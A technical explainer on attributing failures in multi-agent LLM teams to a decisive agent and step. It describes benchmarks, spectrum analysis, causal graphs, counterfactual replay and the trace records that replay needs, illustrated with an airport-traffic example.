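TRAIL's categories are a good starting point for a browsing team, with added categories for missing information in briefs, lost table structure and memory that overrides a page. The developer should count how many runs contain each failure, so that one worker repeating a search 20 times doesn't dominate the totals. The developer should also check a sample of the model's labels by hand.

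The counts still don't show which error made a particular run fail. If a brief omits the word "total", the worker then misreads a heading, and nobody checks the result, the run gets three labels. Correcting one of those errors might have made the answer correct.

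## Finding the step that caused the failure

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run, so that the developer knows what to correct.

### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a definition that many later studies use. It treats a run, *τ*, as a series of steps with one agent acting at each, and sets *Z*(*τ*) to 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent *i* makes a mistake at step *t*. Replace the mistake with a correct action, keep the earlier steps as they were, and let the later ones change in response. This gives a new run, *τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if the original run failed and the new one succeeds:

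$$Z(\tau) - Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 1$$

If a run contains several such mistakes, the decisive error is the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,Z(\tau) - Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 1} t$$

In the airport task, suppose the orchestrator's brief at step 2 omits the word "total", and the worker's report at step 5 gives international traffic. Either adding the word to the brief or replacing the report with one that gave the totals would have led to the right answer. The brief is the decisive error because it came first.

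The definition leaves room for judgement about what counts as a mistake. Suppose the brief was complete and the worker misread an intact table. The decisive error is then the worker's report. A warning about the international column might have prevented the failure, but leaving it out wasn't a mistake.

It is also unclear how well the agents should perform after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If every agent acts perfectly from then on, the earliest mistake will always be decisive, however minor. If the same fallible agents carry on, they may make another mistake and the run may still fail. The replay experiments described below let the same agents continue.

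### Asking a model to read the trace

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures by 127 teams. An algorithm designed 126 of the teams for particular questions, and the remaining one is Magentic-One. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total marking which agent and step caused the failure in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first annotations and settled those by discussion.

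The experts read the logs and visited the websites, so their labels are judgements about what a correction would have done. A later benchmark, Who&When Pro, gets its labels by causing failures: it replays the start of a successful run, inserts one error and lets the run continue. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 12,326 such labels. Inserting the error makes the responsible step much more certain, though inserted errors may differ from those that agents make on their own.

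Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the decisive error in three ways. It could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. These are its accuracies, averaged over the two kinds of team and over tests with and without the right answer to the user's question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
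|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for identifying the responsible agent is right 53.5% of the time. A different method is best at identifying the step, but its accuracy is only 14.2%, barely better than guessing. A model that reads the whole log can compare the agents' behaviour but has trouble finding one step in a long text. Reading one step at a time lets the model examine each more closely, but it stops before reaching the later steps that would show whether the team recovered from the apparent mistake.

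All three methods had a step accuracy close to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. Accuracy was higher when answers near the right step also counted as correct. On Magentic-One's logs, the whole-log method picked a step within five steps of the expert's choice in 43.1% of cases.

Unreliable diagnoses can still be useful when combined. All three methods attributed more failures to Magentic-One's WebSurfer than to any other agent, as did the experts. A developer could therefore use the methods to decide which agent to improve first, but not to explain a particular failure.

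### Comparing repeated runs

Programmers sometimes find faults by running software many times and looking for the parts that run more often in failed runs than in successful ones. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies this method, called spectrum analysis, to teams of agents. Its system, FAMAS, reruns the failed task 20 times. A language model turns each log into entries that record which agent did what and with what result, then groups entries that mean the same thing.

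Suppose an entry appears in *f* of the *F* failed runs and in *s* successful ones. A basic suspicion score is:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{f}{F} + \frac{f}{f+s}\right)$$

For example, 12 of 21 airport runs might fail. If the worker opens an old travel article in ten of the failed runs and one successful run, that action scores 0.87. Calling the search tool, which the worker does in all 21 runs, scores 0.79.

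FAMAS adjusts this score for how active each agent is and how often it repeats an action. These adjustments raised step accuracy on Who&When from 21.2% to 29.3%, and FAMAS identified the right agent in 57.6% of cases. A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, mostly because the team had to repeat the task many times.

The method works only if some runs succeed and others fail. If the orchestrator omits "total" every time and all 21 runs fail, every action that appears in all of them gets a basic score of 1, including the harmless ones. The scores also measure only association with failure, not causation. For example, the old article may be common in failed runs because a poor brief led the worker to it.

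### DCFA's graph of steps

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method meant to trace how one step led to another. A model lists suspicious steps and draws a graph of their connections. It links an earlier step to a later one only if it judges that the later step wouldn't have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to cause it. The model then uses the graph to propose a decisive error.

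A smaller model then examines neighbouring steps in the graph. It writes a corrected version of the run and predicts the team's answer if only steps 1 to *i* had been corrected. If *S*ᵢ is the similarity between the predicted answer and the right one, the value of correcting step *i* is:

$$\Delta S_i = S_i - S_{i-1}$$

DCFA follows the links to steps with a positive value and chooses the decisive error from among them and the original proposal. These are its step accuracies on Who&When, alongside those of other methods:

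| Method | Generated teams (about 9 steps per log) | Magentic-One (about 52 steps per log) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| One step at a time, average of six models | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| FAMAS | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| DCFA, average of six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |

DCFA was best at finding the step that caused the failure in short logs, and FAMAS was best in long ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because FAMAS merges repeated actions, so it has fewer candidates to choose from. DCFA took about five minutes per failure, but it requires the correct answer to the user's question, which a developer has only for test questions.

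DCFA also estimates the effects of corrections without carrying them out. In one run, a team had to find the character missing from a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The WebSurfer returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the Orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and the Assistant invented a solution from them at step 12. DCFA chose step 12 because it estimated that correcting either earlier step would help but not fully resolve the failure. Nobody tested this by giving the Assistant complete definitions. If it had then found the answer, the decisive error would have been at step 8.

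Another way to help a model with long logs is to shorten them. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes DuoTrace, a filter that detects anomalous runs and passes on the relevant parts. It improved the step accuracy of six existing methods by 7.7%.

### EDGE's graph of errors

*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, September 2026) looks for every error in a trace instead of one decisive error. It uses a graph of which kinds of error tend to follow others, built from traces already labelled with TRAIL's or MAST's categories. Each point in the graph is a category, and an arrow from *A* to *B* means that *A* tends to lead to *B*.

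An arrow has to meet two conditions. *A* must usually come first when both errors occur, and *B* must be more common in traces that contain *A*:

$$\text{Prec}(A,B) = \frac{N(A \text{ before } B)}{N(A \text{ and } B \text{ at different steps})} \qquad D(A,B) = P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

The arrow's strength is the square root of the product of these two numbers. Suppose *A* comes first in 75% of the traces that contain both, and *B* occurs in 60% of traces with *A* but only 20% of those without it, a difference of 0.40. The strength is then √(0.75 × 0.40), or about 0.55. In TRAIL's 148 traces, 27 arrows met the conditions, and a statistical procedure that removes indirect connections left 13 of them.

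Hou and colleagues then tested whether removing *A* also reduced *B*. A model rewrote the faulty step to correct *A* and continued the run with every tool output unchanged. Further model calls checked whether *A* was gone and whether *B* still occurred. One arrow that passed this test runs from formatting errors to failures in handling context.

To diagnose a new trace, EDGE gives a model the graph and asks it to list the errors in the trace. EDGE then looks up errors that tend to follow the listed ones and asks the model to check the trace for any it missed. On TRAIL's GAIA traces, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for naming error categories from 33.5 to 42.1 and GPT-4o's from 18.7 to 28.3, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 37.1 to 30.3. When the researchers built the graph from 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest, two models gained 8.4 and 2.4 points.

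The graph helps less with finding where an error occurred. With the graph, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at locating errors in the GAIA traces fell from 35.7% to 30.2%. EDGE is therefore better suited to finding what else went wrong in a run than to picking the step to correct.

### EDGE's repairs

For their tests, Hou and colleagues wrote a repair template for each kind of error. Under the template for a misread tool output, the agent must parse and validate the output before using it, and must cite the output's text for any claim based on it. If validation fails, the agent should take a safe course, such as retrying once, asking for clarification or stopping.

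The validation should fail on the flattened airport table, and the worker would then fetch the page again or report the problem instead of guessing that 15,700 was the total.

The template for agents that answer from memory without calling a tool adds an instruction to verify the answer with a named tool and not to rely on internal knowledge alone. This would suit an airport worker that never searched, but it would do little for one that opened the statistics page, saw 41.2 million and still reported 35.0 million, because that worker had already used the right tool. The template for misread outputs fits the second case better because it makes the worker cite the page's text.

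Hou and colleagues did not test whether these repairs make working teams more accurate. The tests reuse recorded tool outputs, so they also can't show how a worker would handle the result of a search the original run never made.

### When a failure has no single cause

Suppose the airport brief omits "total" and the page converter also strips the column headings. Correcting only the brief may not help, because the worker still can't identify the total in the table, and correcting only the table may leave the worker unaware that the user wants the total. If neither correction alone rescues the run when the same agents continue, the run has no decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition. DCFA's definition would identify the correction that brings the result closest to success, though the developer needs to make both.

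*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts also disagree about which steps were at fault. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 logs from 121 team configurations. Three experts independently marked every step in each log that they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and only one expert marked 56.1%. Some disagreements reflected different ideas of a good plan. For example, one expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

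MP-Bench allows for several answers by ranking steps by how many experts marked them. A model diagnoses each log three times, and its ranking is scored from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the experts'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's logs, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on logs from generated teams, where random guessing scored 0.31. Asking three models from different families once each worked better than asking one model three times, and the best combination scored 0.50 on Magentic-One's logs.

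The evidence from In and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that models scored poorly on Who&When mainly because it accepts only one answer. Their score of 0.44 includes partial credit, so it can't be compared with a step accuracy of 14.2%. The experts also marked every harmful step, so some may have disagreed about how serious an error had to be to count rather than about which error mattered most.

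A developer has to change something even if a failure has several causes. They can reasonably follow the experts' ranking, starting with the steps that everyone considers wrong, or they can ignore the labels and test which change makes the run succeed.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score diagnoses in this way. They used 62 failures by single agents in a simulated retail office, with tasks such as refunding late deliveries. A diagnosing model chooses one step and a replacement action. The software restores the office to its state before that step and carries out the new action, and the original agent continues from there five times. As a control, the agent also continues five times after its original action. If *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score for replacing action *a* with *a′* at step *t* is:

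$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a)$$

Grok 4.7 had the highest average of the 13 models tested in October 2026, at 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between models was statistically significant. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

A failed run can have more than one useful repair. In one example, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models each rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five in the control. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none in the control. But when another model changed a refund at step 42, just one step before the email, the agent never succeeded, compared with three successes in the control.

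### Substitution tests on the airport task

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone who labels a failure by reading its trace can't tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. A developer has to change the suspected cause and run the task again. The tests below illustrate this with the airport task, and their results are what a developer could expect if the run had only one fault.

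The developer restores the run to the point just before the suspected step, changes one thing and lets the same agents continue. To test the brief, the developer replaces the orchestrator's text with the complete version given earlier. If that fixes the run, it's worth repeating the test with only the word "total" added to the original brief, because the complete version also asks for row and column headings, which could prevent a misreading unrelated to the missing word.

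To test the tool output, the developer keeps the original brief but gives the worker a table that labels every number with its year, type of traffic and unit. If the worker now answers correctly, the original output was hard to read or incomplete. The developer then compares that output with the saved web page, as described earlier, to see whether the worker or the converter was at fault.

To test whether the wrong figure could have come from memory, the developer asks the worker's model for the airport's total in 2025, with an empty context and no documents. An answer of 35.0 million shows that it could have, but the worker may instead have found the figure in an old article.

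The developer can get better evidence by changing the page, which applies the edited-passage experiment to a single run. The new numbers must be plausible, add up, and differ enough to show which one the worker used. For example, the developer could change the 2025 row to 17,900 domestic, 25,800 international and 43,700 in total. A worker that reads the right column will report 43.7 million, one that reads the international column will report 25.8 million, and one that relies on memory will still report 35.0 million.

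| Test | Brief omits "total" | Worker misreads the table | Memory overrides the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Rise of 5.4% | Rise of 5.4% | Fall of 11.4% |
| Complete brief | Rise of 4.3%, which points to the brief | Probably still 5.4% | Probably still a fall of 11.4% |
| Correctly labelled table | Probably still 5.4%, because the worker doesn't know which column the user wants | Rise of 4.3%, which points to the table | Probably still a fall of 11.4% |
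| Question without documents | A remembered 35.0 million can't explain the 5.4% | A remembered 35.0 million can't explain the 5.4% | 35.0 million, so memory is a possible source |
| Changed numbers on the page | Worker reports 25.8 million, so it used the page | Worker reports 25.8 million, so it used the page | Worker still reports 35.0 million, so it didn't use the page |

The first two substitutions can distinguish a poor brief from a misread table, but changing the page can't, because either fault leads the worker to the international column. If the worker keeps reporting 35.0 million, the developer should search the worker's context for that number, remove any page or message that contains it, and run the test again. If the figure persists, memory is the likely source.

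Combining changes can reveal a failure with two causes. Suppose the developer tries each version of the brief with each version of the table, ten times each:

| | Original table | Labelled table |
|---|---|---|
| **Original brief** | 1 of 10 succeed | 2 of 10 succeed |
| **Complete brief** | 2 of 10 succeed | 9 of 10 succeed |

Either change alone would seem almost useless, but making both solves the problem. If each change had been enough on its own, the brief would count as the cause under the earliest-step rule. The developer might still repair the converter first if it damages tables in many other tasks.

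### Why one rerun is not enough

A language model can produce different text each time it runs, so a failed task may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step and repeated the agent's original action, 27.7% succeeded.

At that rate, a useless correction would appear to work in more than a quarter of single reruns. A developer who tried four useless corrections once each would have a 73% chance of seeing at least one success:

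$$1 - (1 - 0.277)^4 \approx 0.73$$

Repeating each test makes such mistakes much less likely. The chance that a useless correction succeeds in at least four of five reruns is about 2.3%:

$$5 \times 0.277^4 \times 0.723 + 0.277^5 \approx 0.023$$

The developer also needs control runs that restart the unchanged agent from the same step, because the chance of recovery depends on where the run resumes. In the failure with the incomplete email, the unchanged agent succeeded in none of five attempts from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. Without the control runs, two successes in five after a correction at step 42 might look like progress.

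Five attempts can still be too few. In the same failure, looking up an order at step 34 led to success in three of five attempts, compared with none of five in the control. If three of those ten attempts were going to succeed regardless of the correction, all three would fall in the corrected group by chance about 8% of the time. Ten or twenty attempts per version would give a clearer answer, but each one requires another partial run of the team.

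### What the trace must record

These tests are possible only if the developer can restore the run. A log of messages between agents is not enough. For the airport task, the trace should contain:

- the exact context of every model call, including hidden instructions, the brief and the converted tool outputs
- each web page as the tool first received it, with its address and the time
- every tool call and error message, in order
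- the version and settings of each model and tool
- any files, databases or accounts that the agents could change, as they stood before each step

Without the original page, for example, the developer can't tell whether the converter removed a heading or the airport never published one.

Software may also depend on details that a saved copy leaves out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with tools that failed at random, using a fixed procedure instead of a language model. They saved 24 states, restored them and compared what happened next with the original run. The restored copies matched the saved ones exactly, and the software started from the same random seed. Yet the continuation differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20%.

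The saved copies had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 continuations matched. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because they all had the same error and so agreed in every case. The developer should therefore first restore a run with no changes and check that it behaves like the original.

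A developer may be unable to reproduce a run exactly when using a language model hosted by another company, because the same request can produce different text. The developer then has to compare success rates over many runs.

Web pages, such as the one with the airport's table, may also change between the failed run and the test, so the software should give the worker the saved page instead of fetching it again. But a better brief may send the worker to a page that the original run never opened. That page has no saved copy, so the worker has to read the current version.
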